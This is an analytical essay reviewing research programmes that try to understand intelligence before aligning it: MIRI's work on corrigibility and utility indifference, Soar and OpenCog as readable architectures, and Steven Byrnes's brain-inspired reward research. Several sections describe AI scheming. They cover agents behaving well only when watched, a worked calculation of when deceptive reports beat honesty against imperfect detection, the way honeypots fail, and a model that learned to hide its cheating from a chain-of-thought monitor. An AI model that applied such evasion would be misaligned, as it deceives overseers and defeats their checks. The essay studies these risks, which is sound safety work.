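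Because p has cancelled out, the agent no longer gains by making a press more or less likely for its own sake. *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) explains that such simple changes are attractive because designers can make them even to a reward too complex for people to understand fully, and because the indifference should persist however capable the agent becomes.

The proposal falls short because, by the same equation, the agent plans as though nobody will ever press the button. It will shut down if somebody does, but it has no reason to keep the button working, to prepare for an orderly shutdown, or to make the machines it builds obey the button too. It might even gain by arranging for people to press the button only when things are going badly, because it judges its plans only by how well things go when nobody presses it. Soares and his colleagues found no proposal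 that met all their requirements, and left the problem open.

### How others judged the work, and how MIRI did

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, reviewed five results that MIRI considered especially good. Its technical advisers and eight outside academics mostly found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The advisers' discussion suggested that a bright but unsupervised graduate student might have produced about as much in one to three years. They strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within twenty years.

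Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave it $500,000. It made the grant despite "strong reservations", partly because it thought its assessment might well be wrong, wanted more people and approaches in the field, and credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem in detail when few others did. Richard Ngo has called the money to a significant extent a "participation grant" for the time MIRI's staff spent on the review. Open Philanthropy did give that time as one reason, but said it would not have justified the full amount.

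There are reasons to discount the review. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff, and MIRI predicted beforehand that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much longer discussions. Logical induction was one of the five results, but only two people assessed it because MIRI had not yet written it up. All four technical advisers had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the leading statement of the rival approach, although Paul Christiano, one of the four, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. Still, the concern about deep learning now looks well founded.

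MIRI became more pessimistic. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the engineering-heavy research described in MIRI's 2018 update had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. He was not referring to agent foundations, which MIRI continued to support on a smaller scale. In its 2024 update, MIRI said it now put policy and communication before research because it thought alignment research, including its own, was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and those staff now found it more plausible that building AGI dangerous enough to destroy the world might take few or no new algorithmic ideas.

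A mathematician whom MIRI used to fund blames the organisation more than the approach. He or she argues that MIRI paid too little attention to existing work in learning theory, complexity theory and control theory, and then damaged the approach's reputation by declaring defeat. The effort was also small. Garrabrant has estimated that over a decade MIRI averaged about four agent foundations researchers whose work outsiders could judge.

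When Ngo published his retrospective in 2026, one early contributor to the field replied that agent foundations had little connection to the AIs that companies are developing, and was "only" a very enjoyable kind of mathematics and philosophy. A well-known paper credits this contributor with its main result, on programs that cooperate after proving things about each other's code. Another reader doubted that intelligence was simple enough for a theory like those in physics. Ngo, who now works on agent foundations, answered that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or about life before Darwin. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a simple theory is impossible, but it is weak evidence that one exists, because famous theories come from the fields where somebody found one. Ngo himself allows that other fields have stayed messy.

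### The separability assumption

Much of the doubt about the relevance of these theories concerns the assumption that an advanced AI would have a short decision procedure that people could understand and separate from its world model. AIXI has a structure like this. Its sum over programs is the world model, the maximisation is the decision procedure, and the reward is the aim, so a designer could replace the world model and leave the rest alone. Much early work in agent foundations treated advanced AI as if it would have a similar structure. If it did, theorists could prove things about how an AI chooses without having to read everything it knows.

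LLMs do not fit this picture. Training adjusts one large set of weights, which stores the model's knowledge of geography and its planning habits together. Nobody knows how to extract the part that makes decisions and connect it to a different store of knowledge. A model must learn even concepts such as "hypothesis" and "cause" during training, and stores them in the same tangled way as everything else. Larger models also have not converged on a decision rule that anyone could write on a page.

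Garrabrant defends MIRI's work by saying that it studied agency in general and did not expect real AI to look like its models. Its researchers worked with agents that act on formal proofs because they could say something definite about them. Any capable agent may also need some of the same parts, however people build it. Researchers at DeepMind have proved that an agent that copes well with enough different changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. But a network can contain a world model that nobody can separate from the rest of the network, and the theorem does not show that there is a short decision procedure to go with it.

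### Verdict

By the payoff test, this family has produced several problem statements but no method in practical use. The reward-channel results get a (c) because Africa and Ting built on them in designing their experiment. Embedded agency and corrigibility also get a (c) because other researchers have taken up both problems. Logical induction is probably the finest mathematics here, but it gets a (d) because nobody has used it to specify an AI's values or to oversee an AI. The repaired versions of AIXI also get a (d).

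The understand-first premise deserves more credit for some of these results than for others. The word "wireheading" goes back to experiments in the 1950s on rats that compulsively stimulated their own brains, and engineers came across similar behaviour in AI without AIXI. In one 2017 experiment, a robotic gripper learned to place itself between the camera and an object, so that it seemed to be holding the object. Ring and Orseau's study of an ideal agent gave a reason to think that a cleverer learner would do this more thoroughly, whereas an engineer who saw only the gripper might have expected a cleverer learner to outgrow it. The analysis of utility indifference is useful in a similar way, because it exposed a fault in an attractive idea before anyone had relied on it. But the remedy that Africa and Ting tested, keeping a model's grades out of its own control, requires no theory of intelligence.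 Nobody has yet turned the work on corrigibility into an off-switch that a highly capable AI would have reason to preserve.

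## Cognitive architectures as a route to AI that people can read

Programmers can build a system that, unlike an LLM, keeps its decision procedure separate from its knowledge. A cognitive architecture stays the same from one task to the next, while the knowledge inside it changes. Most people who built one wanted to produce general intelligence or explain the human mind. Some also argued that a mind made of labelled parts would be easier to supervise than one that developed during training.

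### One decision in Soar

Soar, which dates from the early 1980s, is one of the two oldest and most widely used cognitive architectures. Researchers use the other, ACT-R, mostly to model human thinking. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes the hypothesis behind Soar that a program can reproduce the workings of the mind with symbols and rules, without simulating neurons.

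The Soar manual uses the example of three blocks, A, B and C, which start side by side on a table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. One decision cycle goes roughly like this:

1. Working memory holds the current situation as short statements, such as "B1 is a block", "B1 is named A" and "B1 is on the table". In a robot, many of these would come from sensors.
2. Soar compares working memory with its production rules, which have an "if" part and a "then" part. One rule marks a block as clear if nothing is on top of it. Another proposes moving any clear block to any other clear place. Each of the three blocks could go on either of the other two, so Soar proposes six moves, which it calls operators.
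3. Further rules compare the proposals and record preferences, for example that one move is better than another or that Soar should reject a move.
4. A fixed procedure reads the preferences and selects one operator.
5. Rules for the selected operator carry it out. If Soar moves B onto C, they record that B is now on C and that C is no longer clear. Then the cycle starts again.

In the manual's program all six moves are equally acceptable, so Soar picks one at random. If the programmer instead writes nothing about how to choose, Soar reaches an impasse and opens a substate, a separate workspace where it can simulate each move. There it finds that putting B on C leaves only one more move. It passes this result back as a preference, and the original decision can go ahead. Soar also identifies which facts the result depended on and stores a new rule, something like "if B belongs on C and both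 are clear, prefer to move B onto C". This learning, called chunking, lets Soar choose the move next time without opening a substate.

Soar can also learn from reward, by adjusting numbers that estimate how well each operator will turn out. It uses those numbers only when its other preferences don't determine which operator to choose. A programmer can therefore write a rule against collisions, and the robot will not learn to ignore that rule, however much reward a collision would earn. This is attractive for value specification, but it only works for harms that a programmer can describe in a rule.

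### OpenCog and explicit goals

Ben Goertzel, whose OpenCog project began in 2008, made the case for safety more directly. OpenCog stores its knowledge in the AtomSpace, a network of nodes and links. Links can connect other links as well as nodes, so the network can hold a statement about a statement, such as "Tom doubts that Sophia is a robot". *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) introduces a redesigned version with a small example. A programmer enters "Sam is a frog", "Tom is a cat" and "Sophia is a robot", then asks for everything that matches "$x is a robot", and the system finds Sophia. Programs are also stored in the AtomSpace, so the system can examine and rewrite its own code.

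In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) argue that AI should handle goals differently from people. People abandon goals, pursue conflicting ones, and are often wrong about what their goals are. An AI could instead have a few stable top-level goals, derive subgoals from them, and spend much of its effort pursuing them. Separate types of memory would also give a teacher several ways to convey ethics. The AI could compare a new situation with similar cases in its episodic memory, reason from principles in its declarative memory, and build good habits in its procedural memory. Goertzel and Pitt planned to have human players teach OpenCog characters in a shared game world.

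They did not promise that this would work. Other processes in the system might lead it to act against its stated goals. OpenCog also has implicit goals, which are habitual patterns of activity, and an overseer who read only the list of explicit goals would miss them.

Goertzel still considers readability a major advantage. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, he calls a transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, "pretty much a black box". He says people can query the AtomSpace in his system and read the chains of inference.

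### What labels can and cannot do

The safety argument is that if an AI keeps its beliefs, goals and plans in separate labelled stores, an overseer can read and edit them. If a household robot were about to throw away a letter, its owner could look up the plan, find the mistaken belief that the letter is junk mail, and correct it. The same design would help with value specification, because people could edit the goals, and with oversight, because they could read the beliefs and plans.

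For small systems this is largely true. TacAir-Soar, which flew simulated military aircraft to help train pilots, has more than 8,000 rules, and a patient engineer could read all of them. But even in a small system the stores may not be as separate as the argument requires. In the manual's blocks program, a single rule checks whether the tower is finished and, if so, stops the program. The goal is not listed anywhere in working memory, so someone looking there would not find what Soar was trying to do.

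The labels can also mislead. According to the manual, Soar works the same way whether the programmer calls the blocks "blocks", "cubes" or "chandeliers". A label records what the programmer had in mind, but the system's behaviour depends on the rules that use the label. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, complained about this in 1976. He suggested that anyone who had named part of a program "UNDERSTAND" should rename it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anybody that it understood anything.

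### The dilemma of unlabelled entries

The more serious difficulty arises as the system grows. Steven Byrnes presented Mayer with a dilemma in which people must either type in everything the AI knows or let it learn facts for itself, which would fill it with entries that nobody can read.

Suppose programmers type in the robot's knowledge by hand. They enter "tires are black", then have to add exceptions for muddy tyres, tyres with white walls and the red tyres on a toy car. They also need rules for recognising a tyre in a camera image. Byrnes points out that people easily recognise tens of thousands of kinds of object by sight. At a hundred rules for each kind, the programmers would need millions of rules before they wrote any about what the objects are for. TacAir-Soar and a sister program for helicopters are the largest Soar systems anyone has built.

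The obstacle is getting knowledge into Soar rather than storing it. Soar's memories have held tens of millions of items and still responded in real time. Laird graded Soar on 15 abilities that a human-like agent should have, and gave it eight yeses, five partials and two noes, one of them for common sense. Rosie, a Soar agent, has learned more than 60 games and puzzles from spoken or written instruction, but Laird says that without close human guidance it doesn't get "very far" in anything new and cannot form new abstract concepts.

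This limitation helps explain why Soar is readable. Chunking builds new rules out of existing terms, so a person who understands the old rules can usually follow the new ones. A system that invented its own concepts would be more capable, but those concepts would not come with names.

As a young man, Goertzel thought it absurd to encode by hand all the knowledge a human-like mind needs, and he designed OpenCog to learn.

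Suppose a household robot learns by watching families, and its entry 41 becomes active whenever it sees a wet face. Its engineers notice that the entry is active when people cry, so they label it "sadness" and give the robot the goal of keeping it low. The robot then hides the onions, hands towels to swimmers, and ignores a grieving man once he has dried his eyes. The engineers could have found the mistake by testing entry 41 on onions and swimmers, but they would have had to think of those cases first, and there are millions of other entries. They would have a similar problem with a unit in a neural network. If they know which store holds the goals, they know where to look, but the goal still refers to an entry whose meaning they have guessed.

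Mayer replied that restricting the program that generates the entries would be like banning "goto", a command that makes a program jump from place to place. The ban makes code easier to follow, whatever the code is about. He also mentioned a neural network that learned a roundabout way to do clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2, using Fourier transforms. The obvious Python program for this is much easier to understand, so a generator that favoured simple structures might learn the same things in a more readable form.

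Byrnes considered the arithmetic example unrepresentative because the Python version has no unlabelled entries, while any system that copes with the real world will have a great many. He also doubted that a tidier format would reveal what matters most for alignment, such as the difference between advising people and manipulating them. He thought anyone who disagreed could test the idea on existing formats, including the AtomSpace.

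Mayer is right that some ways of storing knowledge are easier to read than others. But he admits he does not know which property would keep dangerous content out of a world model, so his reply is still a proposal for research. Byrnes has the stronger argument on present evidence, though he has not proved that no such property exists.

### Later versions

Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, proposed "cognitive emulation" in 2023. It wanted to build AI from components that reason in steps a person could follow, so that people could predict what the system would be unable to do. Conjecture withheld most of the technical details because it did not want to help companies racing to build more powerful AI. The leading AI companies have not adopted the approach, and its published outline gave outsiders little to test against the dilemma.

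Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, set out a modular design in 2022 that he later called "objective-driven AI". A world model predicts the outcomes of possible actions, a cost module scores those outcomes, and the agent looks for the actions with the lowest cost. Designers would write some of the costs, including guardrails against harm, and learning could not change these costs. As in OpenCog, the objectives have their own clear place in the design. But the predictions are learned numbers without labels, so a guardrail against injuring people works only if somebody can identify injury in those numbers.

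Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, shows how far this approach has come. It is a world model that LeCun's colleagues trained on more than a million hours of video. Researchers gave a robot arm a picture of the result they wanted, and it chose actions whose predicted outcome was close to the picture. This works for goals such as moving a cup, but a picture can't specify that the robot should avoid deceiving anyone. LeCun has since left Meta to develop world models at his own company.

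Cognitive scientists such as Joshua Tenenbaum describe thinking in terms of probabilistic programs, short programs that include random choices. In 2015 Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum published a system that treated a handwritten character as a series of pen strokes and could learn a new character from a single example about as well as people. People could read the learned programs largely because the researchers had supplied the idea of a stroke. For broader subjects, someone would have to supply many more such ideas. More recent work in this tradition uses LLMs to write the programs.

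Soar researchers have had the same idea. *NL2GenSym* (2025) describes using an LLM to write Soar rules from ordinary language, and *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models* (2026) is a more recent example of such work. In *CogRec* (2025), a product recommendation system, Soar queries an LLM when it reaches an impasse, and chunking turns the answer into a permanent rule. This is the most promising way around the dilemma so far, because the knowledge is in words but nobody has to enter it by hand. An overseer can read the new rule, but not the LLM's reasons for suggesting it, and bad answers become permanent too. People could check a few hundred such rules, but not millions.

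### Language models with memories and planners

LLM agents are the most successful descendants of these designs, if they are descendants. Their developers combine a language model with memory, tools and a control program that selects the next step. By 2026 this was a standard way to build an AI that carries out long tasks. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) uses Soar as a model for describing such agents.

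In *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, Fan and Lan (2026) compared ten older architectures with about 50 modern systems, one mechanism at a time. They found that modern agents have many of the old mechanisms, but "often through independent convergence rather than documented inheritance". None of the modern systems they reviewed fully combined Soar's separate workspaces for impasses with its method of turning solutions into rules. Fan and Lan do not claim that adding this combination would make agents work better, and nobody had independently rechecked their classifications. Still, their finding suggests that engineers would have given LLMs memories and planners even if Soar had never existed.

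Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, thinks such agents offer a better way to specify values. *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* begins with an objection from the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, who finds it implausible that a superintelligent machine told to fix climate change would have so little common sense that it would eliminate humanity. Herd answers that an AI can understand a request without having the goal of fulfilling it. But he thinks earlier researchers drew the wrong lesson. They expected an AI to become dangerous very suddenly, so they assumed that people would have to specify its goals before it learned anything. Because neural networks have improved more gradually, developers can stop training once a model understands human values fairly well, and then state the agent's goals in plain language.

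This partly answers Byrnes, because developers don't have to find the entry for "sadness" if the word itself will call up the right knowledge. It helps more with specifying values than with oversight, since developers still can't see what the word has called up. Herd concedes that choosing the wording is hard, and that the resulting alignment would be loose and might not survive further learning or unfamiliar situations. Overseers can also read an agent's written reasoning, which is useful but becoming less dependable.

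Goertzel has moved in the same direction. He and his colleagues report that LLMs were better than most individuals at predicting what very ethical people would do. They suggest giving OpenCog a "brain lobe" made from an LLM to judge proposed actions, with OpenCog's own logic checking the LLM's answers in case somebody tries to trick it. So the team carefully designed OpenCog's memories for moral learning, but now expects to get much of its moral knowledge from a network trained on text. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, Goertzel still maintains that LLMs lack the architecture for human-level AGI and that his design makes a good outcome more likely, though not certain. He has also acknowledged that his approach is in many ways less mature than those of the big AI companies.

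### Verdict

For value specification, Soar's unbreakable rules and OpenCog's explicit goals get a (d), because nobody has used either to set the aims of a highly capable AI. Plain-language goals for LLM agents get an (a), because developers write them every day. But these goals work because the models learned from human text, which owes little to the idea of understanding intelligence first.

The labelled stores of the classical architectures also get a (d) for oversight. People who supervise LLM agents read their logs and memory files, which counts as an (a), but if Fan and Lan are right, most of this would have happened without the older work. Soar might still get a (b), but someone would first need to show that overseers catch more mistakes when an LLM's advice has to pass through readable rules. Systems like CogRec already provide most of what that experiment would need.

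## Reverse-engineering the brain's reward system

Steven Byrnes, who doubted that anyone could read the contents of Mayer's AI, has his own agenda for understanding intelligence first. He thinks human intelligence comes mainly from one large learning algorithm centred on the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. Nobody knows how the algorithm works, but he expects that somebody will eventually reverse-engineer it or reinvent something similar, and that this will produce AGI. He wants to work out beforehand what such an AI would want, and what code its programmers should write so that it wants something good. He isn't trying to bring about AGI himself.

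Byrnes trained as a physicist. The Astera Institute has funded his research since 2022, when he published his 15-post series on brain-like AGI. He revised the whole series in January 2026, and *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (Byrnes, 2026) lists the main changes.

### The two subsystems

The third post of the series, *Two subsystems* (Byrnes, revised 2026), divides the brain according to whether a part "learns from scratch". The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum. Early in life its output is random and useless, like an untrained neural network's, and it becomes useful through experience. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, whose circuits the genome specifies in detail. These circuits give a cold person goosebumps and contract the right muscles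 when somebody vomits. They also send rewards to the learning subsystem, and because the rewards differ between species, similar learning algorithms can produce very different animals. In Byrnes's simplified example, the brainstem rewards a squirrel for burying nuts and a human for having high social status.

This division would explain why the brain processes vision twice. A mouse has to run when a dark shape expands overhead, because the shape may be a bird of prey. The genome cannot attach this reflex to the visual cortex, because the cortex learns its categories from experience and the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will represent birds. The mouse therefore has a cruder detector in its brainstem that connects directly to the circuit for running away.

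For the same reason, the steering subsystem has no direct access to ideas such as debt or popularity. People can want to get out of debt, but only because learning has linked the idea of debt to something the steering subsystem does reward or punish. Byrnes thinks all human motives, including a love of justice, begin in the steering subsystem. He points out that if you permanently set the reward of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns board games and Atari games, to zero, it will make random moves forever and won't start to pursue justice.

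### What neuroscience supports

The evidence for inborn steering circuits is fairly good. Researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control aggression, parenting and sociability, much as other groups control hunger. Human newborns turn towards faces long before they could have learned to value them. The evidence that the brain does some kind of reinforcement learning is also good. Dopamine cells in monkeys fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when an expected reward does not arrive, although neuroscientists still argue about what else these cells signal.

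The claim that the cortex learns from scratch is more controversial. In 2000 Mriganka Sur's group at MIT reported that after they rerouted nerves from ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing, that part came to respond to lines at different angles, much as visual cortex does. Researchers at Harvard later raised monkeys without letting them see faces, and the monkeys did not develop the usual patches of cortex that respond to faces. Both results suggest that what the cortex responds to depends a great deal on experience. But people blind from birth have an area that responds to faces they explore by touch, in about the same place as the face area of sighted people. This is partly compatible with Byrnes's view, because he accepts that the large-scale wiring of the cortex is innate.

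Psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby would go further and say that evolution built specialised modules into the cortex. Byrnes says that Joshua Tenenbaum's school would probably disagree with him too, as would anyone who thinks evolution gave the cortex something like pre-training. He counts the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly among his supporters. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls his picture a "remarkable synthesis", but its author, Adam Marblestone, is one of Byrnes's collaborators.

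Byrnes also admits that his picture resembles the discredited "triune brain" theory, in which evolution added a mammalian brain and then a rational one on top of a reptile's. That theory got the history badly wrong, since the earliest vertebrates already had precursors of all three layers, but his version doesn't need the layers to have evolved in order. He thinks both subsystems are at least as old as vertebrates, and he sees a similar division in fruit flies, where smell signals go both to a region that learns and to a separate one.

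The dispute over the cortex affects his alignment work. If kindness depends partly on concepts that evolution built into the cortex, copying the reward circuits will not be enough to reproduce it.

### One step of learning

Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to be a new variation on actor-critic reinforcement learning with a world model. *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished* (Byrnes, 2022) adds that the AGI's value function would make several kinds of prediction at once. A simpler agent with a single value function shows the basic mechanism.

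Suppose a household robot has a built-in reward for charging its battery. (All the numbers are invented.)

1. The robot is in the hall and its battery is low. Its world model offers two plans, going to the kitchen and going to the study, and predicts what would follow from each.
2. The critic, which is the value function, estimates the reward to come from each plan. It gives the kitchen 5 and the study 7.
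3. The actor, which is the policy, picks the study.
4. The robot finds a free socket there and plugs itself in. It receives a reward of 2 for the first minute of charging, and the critic now expects 10 more.
5. The learning algorithm calculates the prediction error, δ = r + γV′ − V. Here r is the reward, V′ is the critic's estimate for the new situation, and V is its estimate for the plan. If γ is 0.9, then δ = 2 + 0.9 × 10 − 7 = 4.
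6. The study was better than expected, so the algorithm raises the critic's estimate for going there. If it corrects a quarter of the error, the estimate goes from 7 to 8. It also makes the actor more likely to choose the study next time.
7. The world model corrects its own mistakes separately. If it predicted that the study door would be shut, it learns that the door may be open.

The robot has now acquired a desire. *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes a desire as a learned concept that was active just before a reward and so comes to seem good in itself. Nothing in the robot's reward function refers to studies, but the robot wants to be in the study. If its owner removes the socket, the robot will lose this desire after a few disappointing visits. Programmers can therefore choose an agent's reward much more directly than its desires, and a desire that the reward doesn't support may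 not last while the agent keeps learning.

### What programmers would put in the slot

The code of a brain-like AGI would have a place for the reward function, and Byrnes thinks its builders wouldn't know what to put there. He sorts the options into three categories. The first is whatever an agent needs to become intelligent at all, probably including curiosity and perhaps a tendency to pay attention to human speech. The second is everything else that people are born with, such as compassion, guilt and fear of spiders. The third is anything programmers might invent, such as a reward for increasing a company's bank balance.

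He expects them to combine the first category with the third, because this is easy and would work well for a while. An AI rewarded for raising a bank balance would at first do something useful. Once capable enough, it would discover that it could also raise the balance by borrowing money or hacking the bank.

Researchers already see small failures of this kind, and they deal with them by switching the agent off, changing the reward or the training environment, and trying again. Byrnes calls this "the usual agent debugging loop". He argues that it will stop working once an agent is good enough at planning to anticipate being switched off and prepare for it. Its plan might then include behaving well while the programmers are watching. Careful upbringing wouldn't solve the problem either, because a brain-like AGI would keep learning after it left its training environment. Byrnes compares it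 to a child who moves to a distant city and drops the habits their parents insisted on.

He continues because capability researchers don't have to solve this problem. He has known some high-functioning sociopaths who understood science, language and other people well. They could also have answered quiz questions about ethics, but ethics didn't motivate them. An AI with their abilities would obviously count as AGI, so companies can build AGI without finding out how compassion works. If nobody studies it on purpose, companies may not have the answer when they need it.

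Jeff Hawkins, a neuroscience entrepreneur, overlooks this even though he has a similar picture of the brain. In Byrnes's paraphrase, Hawkins argues that reverse-engineering the cortex is safe because a cortex has no goals and is no more dangerous than a map on a table. Byrnes replies that nobody plans to run a cortex by itself. Any useful AGI would also need a steering subsystem, and Hawkins says little about how to design one.

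The argument also partly answers Byrnes's own worry about Mayer's project, that explaining intelligence would help people build it. Working out how the cortex learns would certainly help them, probably much more than working out why people feel guilty.

The asymmetry is real, but RLHF shows that it has limits. AI companies worked hard on rewards for chatbots because a chatbot that ignores its users doesn't sell. Byrnes accepts that companies will fix failures they can see, such as the obvious lies of OpenAI's o3 model. They have much less commercial reason to fix an agent that behaves well until it has a chance to take over. So the problem is likely to be neglected, but that doesn't mean Byrnes or anyone else can solve it.

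### Punishing only what gets caught

Most proposed rewards are what Byrnes calls "behaviorist": they depend only on an agent's outward behaviour and its effects on the world. Game scores are behaviorist, and so is RLHF, because the reward model scores only the text that a model produces. *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that a capable agent trained this way will learn not to get caught, since a penalty for lying in practice penalizes only the lies that somebody detects.

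Suppose an AI agent writes reports for a company and receives 3 points for an honest one. (These numbers are invented too.) A deceptive report earns 10 points if nobody notices and costs 20 if somebody does, and the company catches 20% of them. On average, deception is worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4,

so training will favour it over honesty. The company could monitor the agent more closely, and if it caught more than about 23% of deceptive reports, honesty would be worth more on average.

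But a clever agent could lie only some of the time. Suppose the company checks 90% of reports and the agent learns to recognise which ones. It can be honest in those and lie in the rest, for an average of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = 3.7. That is more than the 3 it would get by always being honest, and the same is true at any level of checking below 100%.

Byrnes uses this point against honeypots, which are fake opportunities to misbehave that let developers catch and punish an agent. He asks readers to imagine a prisoner who has been punished for several escape attempts. Then there is a riot, the guards are dead, the gate is open and a bus is waiting to take people abroad. Nobody would expect the prisoner to stay in his cell, because all he learned from the punishments was which attempts would fail. Byrnes thinks developers should use honeypots to check an agent, but not rely on them to make it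 good.

The prisoner is a slightly unfair example, since he wanted his freedom before he went to prison. An agent that starts training with no desires might simply learn to follow the rules. Byrnes answers that it can't learn to follow them without sometimes breaking them, and sometimes it will get away with it. Some people reply that "follow the rules" is simpler to learn than "follow the rules unless nobody will notice". Byrnes points out that game-playing programs already learn exceptions like this, such as that Pac-Man should avoid ghosts except when they turn blue.

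Paul Christiano has suggested using a reward function that gets smarter alongside the agent. Byrnes concedes that AI assistants might stop an agent from going very far wrong, but says they would miss something, and the agent would still want to do it.

Byrnes agrees that companies have used RLHF for years without producing chatbots that want to launch coups, but he explains that RLHF is too weak to have this effect. Language models get most of their ability from pre-training, and developers deliberately limit how far RLHF can change the weights. RLHF also rewards short pieces of work, so long-term plans bring little benefit. He worries more about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and notes that models trained with it have often lied and cheated.

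His argument is convincing about the incentive, but it doesn't prove that training will produce a schemer. He acknowledges that it "isn't airtight", because reinforcement learning often fails to find the strategy that would earn the most reward.

### Sympathy and approval

Byrnes thinks people are partly an exception, because some of their rewards depend on what they are thinking. If somebody sees a large spider and shuts their eyes, they do not feel safe, even though the brainstem can detect a spider only when it is in view. In Byrnes's account, other circuits learn to predict the brainstem's reaction, and they trigger that reaction when the person merely thinks of a spider nearby. He compares this to a crude form of interpretability, in which the reward function takes some of its input from inside the learned network.

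He thinks social feelings work in the same way. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) proposes a "compassion / spite circuit" in the hypothalamus and brainstem. *Social drives 1* and its sequel, *Social drives 2* (Byrnes, 2025), divide the rewards from this circuit into four types:

| | The other person isn't thinking about me | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
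| **Friend or idol** | Sympathy Reward: their happiness feels good and their suffering feels bad | Approval Reward: it feels good if they like or admire me |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: their suffering feels good | Provocation Reward: it feels good to pick a fight |

Sympathy Reward makes people want to help a friend who is suffering. But a person can also stop their own unpleasant feeling by looking away, or by deciding that the sufferer is an enemy or doesn't matter. On its own, this reward might even favour slipping an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward holds most people back from such things.

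Approval Reward makes people seek credit, avoid blame and follow the norms of those they admire. It also works when they are alone, because imagining a friend's reaction produces a faint version of the same reward, a feeling Byrnes identifies with pride. He guesses that a typical person may imagine such reactions 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing.

An agent with a similar reward might dislike cheating even when it was sure nobody would find out. In the example of the reports, suppose that thinking of itself as a cheat loses the agent 8 points, whether or not the company catches it. A lie that was certain to succeed would then be worth 10 − 8 = 2, which is less than honesty. But the agent could avoid losing the 8 points by finding another way to think about what it was doing, as people often do. Approval Reward also leads people to flatter, to shift blame, and to follow bad norms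 when the people they admire follow them.

A reward that depends on thoughts can therefore go wrong in its own way. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI saw something like this in 2025, when they penalised a model for mentioning cheating in its reasoning. With enough training, the model learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating. Byrnes has yet to explain exactly which rewards of this type would not be subject to his argument about getting caught.

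The biology is also speculative. Byrnes says in a comment on *Social drives 2* that, as far as he knows, the cells that would register friend or enemy are "not yet known to science". He also supports mapping the brain's wiring, which might help to find them. Beren Millidge, another AI researcher, has argued that evolution didn't have to build empathy, because an agent that has learned that its own pain is bad might naturally respond in a similar way to somebody else's. Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that the two situations do have something in common, but that brains easily learn to feel differently about similar things, such as tofu and feta. If Millidge is right, a kind AI may be easier to build than Byrnes thinks, and Byrnes's hypothalamic circuit may be unnecessary.

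### Two plans and their problems

Since at least 2022, Byrnes has had two ideas for aligning a brain-like AGI. The first is to plant a desire directly. Programmers would wait until the AI's world model contained a suitable concept, such as obeying the law, find the activity that represents it, and set the critic to value it highly. The second is to figure out how human social instincts work and write something similar into the reward function. Some people turn out wise and kind, which suggests the second plan could work in principle.

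At the end of 2024, Byrnes felt he had learned enough neuroscience to start applying it to alignment. His review of the following year, *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2025), reports that applying it was much harder. The neuroscience had felt like "zipping down a street", and the new work felt like wading through waist-deep mud. His questions about the brain certainly had answers, and neuroscientists had already run plenty of experiments on them. He had neither advantage when working on how to align an AI that doesn't exist yet.

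He concluded that both plans have "severe issues, which might or might not be solvable at all". His main concern about planted desires is that the AI would keep learning. Like the robot whose owner removed the socket, it might lose a desire that its rewards no longer supported. Even if programmers stopped the critic from changing, the AI would still form new concepts and meet situations unlike any it had seen, and nobody knows what "obeying the law" would come to mean to it. He is also uneasy that no agent has ever had a motivation system like this.

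Byrnes's biggest concern about copying social instincts is that they may only work in human conditions. People think at about the same speed as their neighbours, live among them, and are rarely powerful enough to ignore their opinions. An AGI might have none of these limits. Byrnes suspects that the limits would have to apply for as long as the AI was running, and he doubts that this is feasible.

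During 2025 he came to see the two plans as points on a spectrum. This didn't help, because he dislikes the whole spectrum, but he did gain clearer concepts, including the distinction between rewards for behaviour and rewards that depend on thoughts.

For 2026 he planned to make progress either on a solution, including pseudocode for reward functions and training environments, or on proving that no solution exists. In the January revision he also recommended "reward function design" as a field of its own. Researchers have written much more about how to maximise a reward than about what the reward should be.

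In July, Byrnes published a long post, *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, on the subject he had planned to take up next. Several of his other posts that year were about language models or the dangers of reinforcement learning in general. He has stated the problem more precisely than he did in 2022, but the question of what code would give an AI good motives is still open.

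### If language models don't plateau

Much of the programme's importance depends on what kind of AI reaches AGI first. In his 2025 review, Byrnes guessed that LLMs would stop improving before they became AGI as he defines it, though he conceded that they were still improving.

Language models continued to improve in 2026, and they proved mathematical results that no person had proved before. These proofs are at least a limited counterexample to Byrnes's claim in January that LLMs can't really "figure things out" beyond what people already know, in the way that human societies can.

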